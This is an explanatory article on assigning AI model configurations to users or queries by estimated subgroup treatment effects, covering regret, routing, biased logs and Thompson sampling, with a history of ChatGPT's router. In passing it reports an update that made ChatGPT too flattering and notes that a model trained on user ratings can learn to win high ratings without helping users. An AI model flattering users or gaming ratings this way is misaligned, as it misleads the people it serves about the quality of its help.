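# Matching AI Models to Users and Tasks by Estimated Subgroup Effects

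## The problem of matching AI behaviour to users

Matching AI models to users by estimated subgroup effects is a way to decide which version of an AI system each person or task should get. A provider tries several versions on different people, estimates how well each version works for each kind of person, and gives everyone the version with the best estimate for their kind. Most of the statistical tools come from medicine and economics, where the same problem arises with drugs and job-training programmes. In education, the idea takes the form of aptitude-treatment interaction, a 1970s framework based on the claim that different learners may benefit from different styles of teaching. *Multiple testing when many p-values are uniformly conservative* (2017) cites this framework as a reason to study how effects vary between people.

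AI companies met this problem when their products became very widely used. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too flattering. OpenAI acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference". One remedy is to let people choose their own settings. ChatGPT has had five controls over how it talks since December 2025. Most people have never opened them, according to *These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader* (Komando, 2026), so someone still has to choose the defaults for those people.

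### A writing assistant with two styles

Suppose a company runs a writing assistant in two model configurations, each consisting of a model and its prompt, persona and settings. The direct configuration bluntly lists the faults in a draft, while the supportive one explains each problem and encourages the writer to fix it. The company asks new users how much writing experience they have. It counts a session as a success if the user ends up with a draft that an independent grader accepts. The success rates below are invented.

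| Users | Share | Direct | Supportive | Supportive minus direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 60% | 0.70 | 0.64 | −0.06 |
| Novices | 40% | 0.55 | 0.63 | +0.08 |
| Everyone | 100% | 0.640 | 0.636 | −0.004 |

The options, or arms, are the alternatives that the company can assign, and this table has two. A unit is whatever receives an option, which is a user here but can be a single query in other systems. A covariate, written $X$, is something the company knows about the unit before it assigns an option, such as the answer to the question about experience. The outcome, written $Y$, is what the company measures afterwards, which here is success or failure.

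Each user has two potential outcomes, $Y(\text{direct})$ and $Y(\text{supportive})$: what would happen to that same user under one configuration and under the other. The conditional average treatment effect, or CATE, is the average difference between them among users with the same covariates:

$$\tau(x) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y(\text{supportive}) - Y(\text{direct}) \mid X = x\,].$$

The last column of the table shows these effects. The overall difference is nearly zero (−0.004), so a company that looked only at averages would conclude that style hardly matters.

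An assignment rule is a function $\pi$ from covariates to options; the technical literature calls it a policy. Its value is the average outcome if the company assigned everyone by that rule:

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y(\pi(X))\,].$$

Giving everyone the direct configuration has a value of $0.6 \times 0.70 + 0.4 \times 0.55 = 0.640$, and giving everyone the supportive one has a value of 0.636. Direct is therefore the best single option and the baseline that any targeted rule must beat. The matched rule, which gives experienced users the direct configuration and novices the supportive one, has a value of $0.6 \times 0.70 + 0.4 \times 0.63 = 0.672$. Wager (2024) points out in the textbook draft *Causal Inference* that the best unrestricted rule assigns each user according to the sign of the CATE.

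The regret of a rule $\pi$ is the amount by which its value falls short of that of the best possible rule $\pi^*$, or $R(\pi) = V(\pi^*) - V(\pi)$. All-direct has a regret of 0.032. A company that got the groups the wrong way round would have a value of 0.604, below either single option, and a regret of 0.068. *Contextual Bandits in a Survey Experiment on Charitable Giving* (Athey, Byambadalai and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the simple regret of the rule a company uses after an experiment from the cumulative regret that participants bear during it. The distinction matters for contextual bandits, which are experiments that shift assignment towards whatever seems to work for each kind of unit while they are still collecting data.

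Value defined this way is a plain average. Wager calls the decision maker utilitarian, because a gain to one user offsets an equal loss to another and the measured outcome has to capture everything the company cares about. The notation also assumes that one user's result does not depend on which configuration other users have. This assumption is reasonable for strangers working alone but doubtful for a class of students who share their drafts.

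### Why prediction is not enough

Nobody can see both potential outcomes for one user. A novice who has just finished an essay with the supportive assistant cannot go back and write it for the first time with the direct one. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. His examples were a fourth grader, who can take only one of two year-long arithmetic programmes, and a light switch, which anyone can flick on and off to compare the results. Even with the switch, they must assume that the light was not already flickering for some other reason. Users are like the fourth grader, but stored test queries are like the switch, since a company can send the same query to two models and grade both answers.

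Holland's solution is to use different units to estimate an average effect instead of an individual one. If the company assigns configurations at random, the novices who got the supportive configuration are comparable with those who got the direct one, so the difference between their success rates estimates the CATE for novices.

A subgroup's average effect can hide large differences between its members, though. Among experienced users, the success rate is 0.06 higher with direct than with supportive. This could mean that 6% of them succeed only with direct and nobody succeeds only with supportive, but the same two success rates would also appear if 36% succeeded only with direct and 30% only with supportive. In that case, the matched rule would give the wrong configuration to 30% of experienced users. No amount of data on these two groups would reveal this, but better covariates might.

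This comparison relies on random assignment, which ordinary usage logs lack. Suppose the company had earlier let its staff choose, and they gave the supportive configuration to 90% of novices and 10% of experienced users. The logs would then show a success rate of about 0.69 for direct and 0.63 for supportive. The true overall difference is 0.4 points, so almost all of this gap of nearly six points would come from which users received which configuration. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, describe the same problem for a router, the software that decides which model answers a query. If a router sends harder queries to the larger model, that model can look worse in a simple comparison of the logs. To correct for this, an analyst needs to know the assignment probability, which is the chance that a unit with given covariates had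 of receiving each option, and that nothing else relevant influenced the choice.

Predicting outcomes is a different task from estimating effects. The company could train an excellent model to predict which users will fail with the direct assistant, and it would flag the novices. But the company couldn't tell from their low success rate of 0.55 whether the supportive assistant would help them or they would fail with both. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) warn in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that systems in real use can predict well and still fail to improve anyone's outcome. One of their examples is Wisconsin's early warning system for school dropouts, which an observational study suggested had little or no effect on students' success.

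Predicted risk can be a poor guide to who will benefit from help, as a field experiment in New York shows. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) analysed reminders to renew financial-aid applications, which colleges sent to randomly chosen students in a population of more than 53,000. The reminders raised on-time filing by 6.4 percentage points in 2017 and 12.1 in 2018. When only some people can be helped, a common practice is to pick those most at risk, here the students with the lowest predicted chance of filing. Choosing students this way did very badly. The reminders worked best on students with middling chances, who needed only a little encouragement. In one year of the experiment, reminding half the students by the paper's preferred rule would have kept about 75% of the benefit of reminding everyone.

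In the same experiment, flexible machine-learning estimates of the CATE were noisy, and a simple model built on predicted filing rates did substantially better. Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021) argue in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* that targeting by predicted outcome can beat targeting by estimated effect when effects are small and outcomes are informative about them, because outcomes are much easier to estimate. But whether to target people with low, middling or high predicted outcomes is a causal question, and in New York it took a randomised experiment to answer it.

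### Differences in effect are not enough either

If novices in the writing example succeeded at a rate of 0.65 with the direct configuration and the other numbers stayed the same, the effect of the supportive style would be −0.06 for experienced users and −0.02 for novices. The effect would still differ threefold between the groups, and the matched rule would still give a success rate of 0.672. But using the direct configuration for everyone would give $0.6 \times 0.70 + 0.4 \times 0.65 = 0.680$, and no rule based on experience could beat that.

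There is no longer a crossover, meaning a difference between subgroups in which option is best. Statisticians call a crossover a qualitative or disordinal interaction, and they call an interaction quantitative or ordinal if subgroups differ only in the size of the effect. Dusseldorp, Doove and van Mechelen (2015) note in *Quint* that if one therapy is better in every subgroup, the optimal assignment is to give it to everyone. Their software for clinical trials therefore sorts patients into those who do better with treatment A, those who do better with B, and those for whom the choice makes no clear difference.

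Li and Brunskill (2026), in *A Statistical Test for the Benefits of Personalizing Interventions*, put the condition in a formula. The gain from personalising is

$$\psi = \max_{\pi} V(\pi) - \max_{a} \mathbb{E}[Y(a)],$$

the value of the best rule minus the value of the best single option. In the original writing example this is $0.672 - 0.640 = 0.032$. All of it comes from novices, since experienced users get the direct configuration either way: 40% of users times an effect of 0.08. In the altered example it is zero. Varying effects, as Li and Brunskill say, are "necessary but not sufficient".

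In real data, personalising sometimes produces a clear gain and sometimes does not. In a trial comparing a drug, psychotherapy and the combination for chronic depression, earlier researchers had learned an individualised rule from 50 covariates on 647 patients, and the rule recommended the combination for every patient. Li and Brunskill also found no significant gain from personalising in this trial. For behavioural prompts in online courses, with almost 200,000 participants, they estimated that personalising raised completion by 0.18 percentage points, give or take 0.26. Personalising did help with jokes. Choosing among ten jokes by a person's ratings of 90 others raised the average rating by 0.134 out of 5 compared with showing everyone the overall favourite, a small but clear gain. Choosing an assistant's tone of voice seems more like choosing a joke than choosing a depression treatment,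 so personalising it may help, but this is a guess that still needs to be tested by experiment.

In theory, the best rule can never do worse than the best single option, because "give everyone direct" is itself a rule. But a rule that a company learns from finite data can do worse, because finding the best option for each subgroup takes far more data than finding the best option overall. Li and Brunskill add that personalised systems cost more to run and break more easily. Both problems reduce the net benefit of a gain like 0.032.

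### Other things a developer can match

The same structure appears throughout the development of language models. Frauen and colleagues argue that many engineering choices are causal questions of the form "what would have happened under a different choice?" They describe each question with a context $X$, a choice $A$ and an outcome $Y$.

| Stage | Context $X$ | Choice $A$ | Outcome $Y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
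| Pretraining | Data sources and training context | Proportions of each source in the mixture | Performance of the trained model |
| Preference learning | Prompt | Pair of responses shown to an annotator | Which response the annotator prefers |
| Routing | User's query | Model that answers it | Usefulness, for instance quality minus the cost of delay |
| Choice of prompt or text | Conversation history, user features, retrieved documents | The text or prompt | Satisfaction, task success or clicks |
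| Evaluation | Test prompt | Model under evaluation | Annotator's or judge's rating |

Some rows fit the matching problem better than others. Routing has the same structure as the writing assistant example, with queries in place of users, and the writing assistant is itself a case of prompt choice. Preference learning fits loosely, because the annotator compares both responses and the aim is to learn what people like rather than to assign the best pair. Frauen and colleagues propose a research programme more than they report results. For routing, they leave open whether the prompt and the logged context contain enough information to correct for how the old router assigned queries. If they don't, the estimates will be biased, and more logged data will make them more precise without removing the bias.

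Matching has two main uses. In the more familiar one, the units are users or tasks, and the options are models or configurations. In the other, the unit is a model and the treatment is its training data. A developer asks which training set would most improve a particular model, given what is known about that model beforehand. The definitions of CATE, value and regret are the same in both uses. The practical difference is that retraining a model on every candidate mixture is often infeasible, as Frauen and colleagues note.

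### The order of the work and the question of survey answers

The company first decides which options to compare, what counts as success and what to ask its users. It then collects data, ideally with random assignment, estimates the effects and turns the estimates into a rule. Wager recommends testing the rule on a second set of data before deploying it. This has to happen before full deployment because once the rule alone decides which option each user gets, assignment is no longer random, and the company can learn nothing more about the effects without extra assumptions.

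In the writing example the company knew who was a novice, but in practice it has a survey answer, which is a proxy, a measured variable that stands in for something else. If a quarter of users in each group misreport their experience but respond to the two styles like the rest of their true group, the value of the matched rule drops from 0.672 to 0.655, which removes more than half of its gain over all-direct. People might also answer carelessly, or learn which answer gets them the assistant they like. Answers about experience may also track age or first language, in which case the company is sorting people by traits it never meant to use. The estimates for each subgroup are also noisy, and a rule can end up fitting the noise. The central question is whether a company can safely use survey answers to decide who gets which AI behaviour under these conditions.

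## Choosing the options, the outcome and the questions

Later analysis can't make up for a poor choice of options, outcome or survey questions. If the writing company's two configurations hardly differ, the experiment will find nobody worth matching. If the company counts star ratings as success, it may choose whichever style flatters people most.

### Options

An option can be a whole model, a persona prompt or a level of reasoning effort, meaning how long a model works on a problem before it answers. Swapping models changes knowledge, speed, price and tone at once. A persona prompt mostly changes the manner of the answer, takes almost no effort to write, and may still work after the company replaces the underlying model.

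Prompts may be enough to match people's tastes. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) estimated tastes from about 115,000 votes on Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous answers to their question. They then simulated several ways of serving each user and compared each with a baseline of giving everyone Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Picking the best of ten models' answers for each user and question beat the baseline 65% of the time, and describing the user's tastes in Gemini's prompt beat it 68% of the time. Both figures are predictions from a model of preferences and assume that the company already knows what each user likes. Users' preferences about links account for 42% of the prompts' gain over a fresh answer from Gemini.

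Levels of reasoning effort are ordered, and neighbouring levels may be hard to tell apart. ChatGPT has had a slider for them since August 2026 (OpenAI, *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, 2026). A setting can also change while its label stays the same. In January 2026 OpenAI shortened the standard and light thinking times of its GPT-5.2 Thinking model and, by mistake, the extended one too. It restored the extended setting on 4 February, according to its *Model Release Notes*. An experiment on the extended setting that ran across either date would have mixed two treatments under one name, so a company needs to keep each configuration fixed until the experiment ends.

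Comparing options takes far fewer users when the options differ clearly. To have an 80% chance of detecting the supportive style's 8-point advantage among novices, at the usual 5% significance level, the writing company needs about 590 novices in each configuration. If a milder supportive prompt had only a 4-point advantage, the company would need about 2,400 in each, because the required number is inversely proportional to the square of the difference. If the company divides the same users among ten configurations instead of two, each gets a fifth as many users, and the company has more chances to mistake a configuration that did well by luck for a good one.

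Even well-known models can overlap in accuracy more than their rankings suggest. Fradkin and colleagues had an AI judge score the accuracy of every answer in their sample. Differences between the models' average scores explained only 9% of the variation, and the rest was among answers from the same model.

Commercial routers tend to have too many options. In *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, Wang, White and colleagues (2026) tested six routers in 14 settings on 800 tasks, from coding and mathematics to office work. None beat a weighted coin flip between two well-chosen models at the same average cost, and the worst fell 10.5 percentage points short. A roster of two or three models came close to the best accuracy that routing by difficulty could achieve. Mid-priced models rarely offered good value, and no model was specialized enough to be worth adding for particular queries. Once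 the right two models were chosen, a clever rule for picking between them added little, and even the router that Wang and colleagues built did no better than the coin flip. On measured correctness, strong models tend to be strong at everything, so there is little crossover to exploit.

### Outcomes

The choice of outcome can determine whether there is a crossover. Suppose a reasoning model raises the chance of a correct answer, compared with a faster model, by 2 percentage points on easy questions and by 20 points on hard ones. If only correctness counts, every question should go to the reasoning model, so matching has no benefit. If the company decides that a long wait is as bad as a 5-point drop in the chance of a correct answer, the easy questions should go to the faster model.

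Ratings are immediate and plentiful, but they measure users' first impressions of an answer. The personalised router in Fradkin and colleagues' simulation pleased users more than the baseline but chose models with lower benchmark scores, averaging 63 on a common index against 70. That may be fine for a chat about holiday plans. In the writing example, suppose that both experienced users and novices rate the supportive style higher. A rule fitted to ratings would then give everyone the supportive configuration, and 63.6% of users would finish with an acceptable draft. That is slightly fewer than if everyone got the direct style, and well below the 67.2% under the matched rule. The problem gets worse if the company also trains a model on the ratings, because the model can learn to get high ratings without helping users.

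Retention (whether people come back) takes longer to measure and is closer to what keeps a company in business. But it doesn't distinguish between usefulness, speed, habit and dependence as reasons for returning, and a novice who learns to write without the assistant and stops using it counts as a loss.

Measured correctness doesn't depend on how charming an answer is, but it requires an answer key or a competent grader, and how a company adds it up matters. Routers are usually scored on accuracy and total cost. Wang and colleagues showed that a router can do well on this measure by using the expensive model wherever answers are short. When they sent the fifth of queries with the shortest expected answers to the stronger model, accuracy was only 1.6 points lower than when they sent the hardest fifth, at 1.5% of the price. They call this "accuracy hacking", but it may be a reasonable way to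 save money if a company values all correct answers equally. Their objection is stronger if users care more about long, hard problems, in which case the outcome should give those problems more weight.

Later wellbeing, such as whether novices write more confidently on their own after three months, may be the most important outcome for the company, but it is also the hardest to use. One writing assistant probably has a small effect on wellbeing, so detecting it takes a lot of users, and many of them won't answer a follow-up survey. If the direct style drives discouraged novices away, those who remain to answer will look better off than the group that started. A practical compromise is to choose the rule by an outcome that arrives quickly, such as accepted drafts, and to follow a smaller random sample for long enough to notice harm.

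### ChatGPT's router

OpenAI ran into a conflict between outcomes on a very large scale. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it gave ChatGPT a router that sent each question to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. The idea was not new. William Falcon, head of the AI platform Lightning AI, told Fortune (2025) that ensembles of models had been around since about 2018. But few had tried it on hundreds of millions of people, most of whom had never chosen a reasoning model themselves.

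According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, the router's covariates were the type of conversation, its complexity, whether the answer needed tools and any explicit request such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on signals that included when users switched models, which responses they preferred and the measured correctness of responses. It did not name waiting time as a signal, although a user who switched to the fast model may well have been impatient.

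The router increased the use of reasoning models. Shortly after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that use had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among subscribers to the paid Plus plan, as The Decoder reported. But many users found the system opaque, and OpenAI soon let them choose manually between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking", a change described in The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*. Altman still expected most people to want Auto.

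OpenAI also used the router for safety, sending conversations that showed acute distress to reasoning models. On 3 October 2025 it began sending them to GPT-5 Instant, a fast model, instead. It reported that an update had made this model handle them just as well, which removed the reason for matching them to reasoning models.

On 11 December 2025 OpenAI stopped switching models automatically for people on ChatGPT's free and $5-a-month Go plans. These users now got the fast GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected Thinking from a menu. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* said the change was "to maximize choice". WIRED's *OpenAI Rolls Back ChatGPT’s Model Router System for Most Users* (2025) cited a source familiar with the matter, who said the router had reduced the number of people using ChatGPT each day. Reasoning models can take minutes to answer, and most consumers don't want to wait, even for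 a better answer. Chris Clark, chief operating officer of OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many models, told WIRED that watching "thinking dots for 20 seconds" is not very engaging. Reasoning also costs more to run, and Gizmodo interpreted the change as a way to save money.

These explanations are compatible, and the public evidence can't distinguish between them. The report that daily users fell comes from one unnamed source, who gave no figure and no comparison with similar people who didn't have the router. If the report is right, the router may have given people more correct answers and still failed on retention. An overall fall also wouldn't mean that the router was bad for every free user. People with hard questions may have benefited while people who wanted a quick reply left. A company would need subgroup estimates to find that out. OpenAI's next step suggests that speed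 mattered. In January 2026 it shortened default thinking times because, it wrote, "users prefer faster responses".

OpenAI has since scaled back automatic switching on the paid plans as well. By spring 2026, users had to turn it on under "Configure", The Decoder reported. In the autumn, Plus and Pro subscribers on the web chose the amount of thinking themselves, while Business customers could still have ChatGPT add more thinking automatically, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*.

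OpenAI is now trying automatic choice again in Dots, its personal agents that keep working on a task between conversations. Dots started on a single model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. In early November, Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI said that they would choose among several models and even switch models for different parts of one task, as Sood (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Dots are getting smarter*. One of the added models, GPT-6.1 Terra, is faster and, in Sottiaux's view, has a more pleasant personality.

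The unit here is a step in a task instead of a user's question. Delay probably matters less when nobody is watching the screen, which removes one likely cause of the earlier trouble. But the outcome of a single step is harder to define. A fast model might misread a hotel's cancellation terms, and the mistake might be noticed only after the agent has planned the rest of the trip.

### Combining expert scores with ratings

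Good outcome data are expensive. A company might be able to pay experts to grade a few hundred answers, but have many thousands of ratings from users or an AI judge. Training a router on the expert grades alone wastes most of the data, but pooling the two sets treats every rating as if it were an expert grade.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Router*, found a neat way to use both. They consider a premium model and a cheaper one, and define $m(q)$ as the premium model's average advantage on query $q$ when experts or expert-written rubrics do the scoring. The same advantage according to preference ratings is $\eta(q)$. The difference between them is

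$$\Delta(q) = m(q) - \eta(q).$$

Here the treatment is the method of evaluation. Each query's two potential outcomes are the advantage that expert scoring would show and the advantage that a preference rating would show. For most queries, the company sees only one of them. $\Delta(q)$ is the average difference between the two outcomes for queries like $q$, so it is a CATE. Zhang and colleagues estimate it with two standard methods, the R-learner and the DR-learner.

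Once they have an estimate $\hat\Delta(q)$, they add it to every preference rating and pool the corrected ratings with the expert scores. Suppose that, on one kind of medical question, raters on average slightly prefer the cheap model's breezy answers ($\eta = -0.1$), while expert scoring puts the premium model ahead by 0.3. The correction is then 0.4. A single rating of −1 becomes −0.6, which still favours the cheap model, but the average over many ratings for this kind of question becomes 0.3, in line with the expert scoring. The router sends a query to the premium model if that model's estimated advantage exceeds $w$, the smallest gain in quality that the company thinks is worth the extra cost.

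Zhang and colleagues tested the method on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with scoring rubrics that 262 physicians helped to write. The premium model was Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheap one was Gemma 3 12B. The training data contained 100, 500 or 1,000 expert-style scores, with preference ratings for the remaining queries. The researchers repeated each test 100 times on 500 held-out queries. The corrected routers beat both simple pooling and the router trained on expert-style scores alone, especially when those scores were scarce. The R-learner version consistently did best. Pooling without correction gained little even with plenty of expert-style scores.

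The test was easier than real life in two ways. First, the same AI model, GPT-5-mini, produced both kinds of score, once with the physicians' rubric and once without, so the method only had to correct for the missing rubric and not for the other biases of real crowds. Second, the researchers split the queries at random between the two kinds of score. In practice, experts may grade only diagnoses while the public rates only chats about diet. The company then has no query type with both kinds of score, so it can't learn the correction for either.

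The writing company could apply the same idea to users as well as queries. Its independent grader could score a random sample of drafts, while the company collects user ratings on the rest and estimates how the gap between scores and ratings varies between novices and experienced writers. If novices overrate the supportive style and experienced writers don't, a single correction for everyone would be wrong.

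### What to ask, and when

A useful covariate helps the company predict which option will do better for a user, and the company must know it when making the choice. Survey answers can be available by a user's first session, but users can skip the questions. Data on past behaviour takes time to build up but doesn't depend on users answering anything. The text of a query is always available. A company can also combine sources, as OpenAI does when it uses stated age and usage patterns to predict whether an account belongs to a minor.

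A query's text reveals more about its topic than about which model to pick. The commercial routers that Wang and colleagues tested mostly sorted queries by which benchmark they came from, and their choices correlated only weakly with difficulty (0.20 at most). In Fradkin and colleagues' simulation, a router that chose a model from the prompt alone, before any answer existed, won 50% of the time against the single best model, which is no better than giving everyone that model. A router that instead used tastes learned from 40 of the user's past choices won 53% of the time, and one that used both won 54%. A writing company could hardly ask a new user to judge 40 pairs of drafts for so small a gain. Asking one good question may be more practical, if such a question exists.

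Each extra question also leaves fewer users in each group. Five yes-or-no questions divide users into 32 groups. If 10,000 users are spread evenly over those groups and two configurations, each combination gets about 156 people, far short of the 590 the company needs to detect an 8-point effect. The company will usually learn more from a few questions, each asked for a specific reason, than from a long questionnaire.

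The company must ask its questions before it assigns a configuration, because the configuration can change the answers. Suppose it asks about experience only at the end of the session, and a quarter of the novices given the supportive style now call themselves experienced because their drafts succeeded. Everyone else answers as they would have at the start. Under the supportive style, the group recorded as experienced gains these successful novices, and its success rate rises from 64% to about 69%. The remaining novices succeed only 51% of the time, compared with 55% under the direct style. The supportive style now seems slightly worse for both groups. Even though it randomised correctly and nobody lied, the company would choose the direct style for everyone and lose the whole benefit of matching.

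In a conversation, a router can likewise safely use the user's first message, but not the fourth, which is partly a reaction to the model's first three replies. Behaviour from before the experiment is safe to use, whichever configuration the user had then, as long as the company goes on to assign configurations at random.

### When the answers are wrong

Even when the company asks at the right time, some people will misreport their experience. If 20% of each group do so, and still respond like the rest of their true group, the value of the matched rule is

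$$0.6\,(0.8 \times 0.70 + 0.2 \times 0.64) + 0.4\,(0.8 \times 0.63 + 0.2 \times 0.55) = 0.658.$$

The gain over giving everyone the direct style falls from 0.032 to 0.018. More generally, if a share $e$ of each group misreports, the gain is $0.032 - 0.068e$, which reaches zero when about 47% misreport.

| Share misreporting | Effect among self-described novices | Effect among self-described experienced users | Gain over all-direct |
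|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +0.080 | −0.060 | 0.032 |
| 10% | +0.060 | −0.050 | 0.025 |
| 20% | +0.042 | −0.040 | 0.018 |
| 30% | +0.025 | −0.029 | 0.012 |

The errors also make the remaining gain harder to detect. With 20% misreporting, the supportive style's advantage among self-described novices is only 4.2 points, and the company needs about 2,100 of them in each configuration to find it, instead of 590. The company doesn't need to know who is truly a novice, though, because the rule will be applied to people who *say* they are novices. A randomised experiment gives unbiased estimates of the effects among those people, and the estimates stay valid as long as people keep answering in the same way.

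Personality questionnaires have the same problem, though it is less visible. A score's reliability is the share of its variation that reflects real differences between people rather than noise. The Ten-Item Personality Inventory, which Gosling, Rentfrow and Swann published in 2003, measures each of five broad traits with two items. When people took it twice, six weeks apart, the average correlation between their two scores on a trait was about 0.72. Suppose a company takes this as the reliability and splits users at the midpoint of a trait such as extraversion. If scores and errors follow bell curves, about 18% of users will land on the wrong side, close to the 20% in the writing example. Doubling the number of items, with new ones as good as the old, would raise the reliability to about 0.84 and cut the errors to 13%. Even a reliable scale doesn't guarantee that extraverts and introverts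 do better with different assistants.

Specific questions probably help. Modesty or pride is less likely to affect answers to "How many pieces longer than 1,000 words did you finish last year?" than to "Are you an experienced writer?" The company can also ask some users the same question again a few weeks later. If each answer has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, 32% of people will give two different answers, so the company can estimate the error rate from the rate of disagreement. To identify novices who are sure both times that they are experts, the company would have to compare answers with something else, such as a grader's assessment of the first draft the person brought in, before either assistant edited it.

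## Collecting data that shows who benefits from what

Once the writing company has chosen its two configurations, its outcome and its question about experience, it needs data on how novices and experienced users do with each configuration. This data can come from a trial, a contextual bandit or existing logs. A trial gives every user the same fixed chance of each configuration. A bandit shifts those chances as results come in, so that fewer participants get the worse option. Logs take almost no extra work to collect, but an old router or the staff's habits determined which users got which configuration.

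### A trial with fixed chances

In the simplest trial, the company randomly assigns each new user to one of two configurations, with equal probability, and keeps them on it throughout. Randomizing each session instead would produce more data points, but people carry over what they learn. A novice might do well with the direct style on Tuesday because of what they learned with the supportive style on Monday.

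The earlier figure of about 590 novices in each configuration comes from their two success rates, 0.55 and 0.63:

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{0.55 \times 0.45 + 0.63 \times 0.37}{0.08^2} \approx 590.$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting the effect. The company therefore needs about 1,180 novices. Since novices make up 40% of users, it has to enrol about 3,000 people in all. The other 1,800 are experienced users, and the company has a 77% chance of detecting direct's 6-point advantage among them.

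The smallest group determines the size of the trial. If only 5% of users were novices, the company would have to wait for about 23,600 people to sign up, although it could leave most of the experienced users out of the experiment. Dividing users into more groups also increases the number needed. The table shows how many users the company needs if all groups are the same size and have the same success rates as novices.

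| Number of groups | Users needed, testing each group at 5% | Users needed, keeping the overall risk of a false finding below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,400 | 2,900 |
| 4 | 4,700 | 6,700 |
| 8 | 9,400 | 15,400 |
| 32 | 37,700 | 77,100 |

The last column uses a stricter threshold for each group, 5% divided by the number of groups. Without it, a company that tested 32 groups in which style made no difference would expect to find one or two false effects.

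An uneven split is sometimes more efficient. *Adaptive Experimental Design for Policy Learning* (Kato, Okumura and colleagues, 2025) studies experiments whose only aim is a good final rule. With two options, it recommends giving each a share of users proportional to the standard deviation of its outcome, which the experimenter estimates during the experiment. For novices this would mean 51% direct and 49% supportive, so assigning them by coin flip is fine. But if the outcome were editing time, and its standard deviation were 30 minutes under direct and 10 under supportive, direct should get 75% of the users.

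### Why logs mislead

A company with years of logs may wonder why it should run a trial. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all queries are easy and half are hard, and that an old router sent them to a small or a large model as follows.

| Queries | Share sent to the large model | Small model correct | Large model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10% | 90% | 94% |
| Hard | 90% | 40% | 60% |

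The large model is better on both kinds of query. If it answered every query, it would be right 77% of the time, against 65% for the small model. But in the logs, the large model is right only 63% of the time and the small one 85%, because the large model got most of the hard queries.

If the company knows the assignment probabilities, it can undo this. Out of 1,000 logged queries, the large model answered 50 easy ones, 47 of them correctly, and 450 hard ones, 270 of them correctly. An easy query had a 10% chance of reaching the large model, so each one that did counts as 10 queries, and a hard query had a 90% chance, so each counts as 1/0.9. The company therefore estimates that the large model would answer $47/0.1 + 270/0.9 = 770$ of the 1,000 queries correctly if it received them all, which matches the true figure.

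This correction depends on three assumptions:

- **No unmeasured confounding.** Among queries with the same recorded covariates, nothing else that affects the outcome influenced the choice of model. If the router also moved users to the large model after they complained, and the logs don't contain the complaints, the correction will still be unfair to the large model. Frauen and colleagues recommend sensitivity analysis, which asks how much a hidden influence of this kind could change the result.
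- **Overlap.** Every kind of query had some chance of reaching every model. A router that sends all queries above a difficulty cutoff to the large model breaks this assumption completely. The logs then contain no hard queries answered by the small model, and no statistical method can supply them.
- **No interference.** The outcome of one query doesn't depend on which models answered the others. This fails if sending too many queries to the large model slows it down for everyone.

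A randomised trial guarantees the first two assumptions, but not the third.

In *Causal LLM Routing*, Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis (2025) trained a router on data in which only one model had answered each query. They measured the outcome as the quality of the answer minus $\lambda$ times its cost, where $\lambda$ reflects how much the user minds paying. From the query's text, they predicted each model's outcome and estimated the probability that the system that originally routed the queries would have chosen that model. They combined these in a doubly robust score, which uses the observed outcome to correct the prediction and gives the correction more weight when the chosen model was an unlikely choice. With enough data, the score is reliable if either the predictions or the probabilities are right. They then trained a neural network to choose models so as to minimize the estimated regret.

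They tested the method on SPROUT, a benchmark with answers from 13 models to 44,241 prompts. To imitate logs, they kept only one model's answer to each prompt, choosing accurate models more often. With cost ignored, their router scored 85.0 out of 100, compared with 66.9 for a router trained without any correction for selection and 86.0 for one trained on all 13 answers. Predicting the outcome separately for each model and picking the model with the highest prediction scored 83.3, so most of the improvement didn't require the full method.

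At two of the eleven values of $\lambda$ they tried, their router had the best score of any method trained on the logs, and this score was identical to two decimal places in ten repetitions with fresh logs. This is probably because the router sent every query to the same model. If so, no method trained on the logs did better at those two values of $\lambda$ than using one model for every query.

The artificial logs also had far better overlap than many real ones. A model that answered perfectly was at most 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as one that failed, so every model had at least a 3% chance of being chosen for every prompt. The results show that the correction can work when each model has a reasonable chance of being chosen for each prompt, but they don't show whether it would work on logs from a real router that nearly always sends similar prompts to the same model.

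### Linear Thompson sampling, step by step

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, is one of the oldest methods for running a bandit. It picks each option with a probability equal to the current probability that the option is best. Agrawal and Goyal (2012), in *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoffs*, analysed a version that assumes the average outcome is a weighted sum of the covariates.

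For the writing company, let $x = (1, 1)$ for a novice and $x = (1, 0)$ for an experienced user. Each configuration $a$ has two unknown weights, $\theta_a$: the success rate of experienced users, and the amount to add to it for novices. The company keeps a matrix $B_a$, which records what kinds of users have had the configuration, and a vector $f_a$, which adds up the covariates of those who succeeded. At the start $B_a$ is the identity matrix and $f_a$ is zero. For each new user, the algorithm does the following:

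1. It estimates the weights of each configuration as $\hat\theta_a = B_a^{-1} f_a$.
2. It draws random weights $\tilde\theta_a$ from a normal distribution with mean $\hat\theta_a$ and covariance $v^2 B_a^{-1}$, where $v$ controls how much it explores.
3. It gives the user the configuration with the highest value of $x^\top \tilde\theta_a$.
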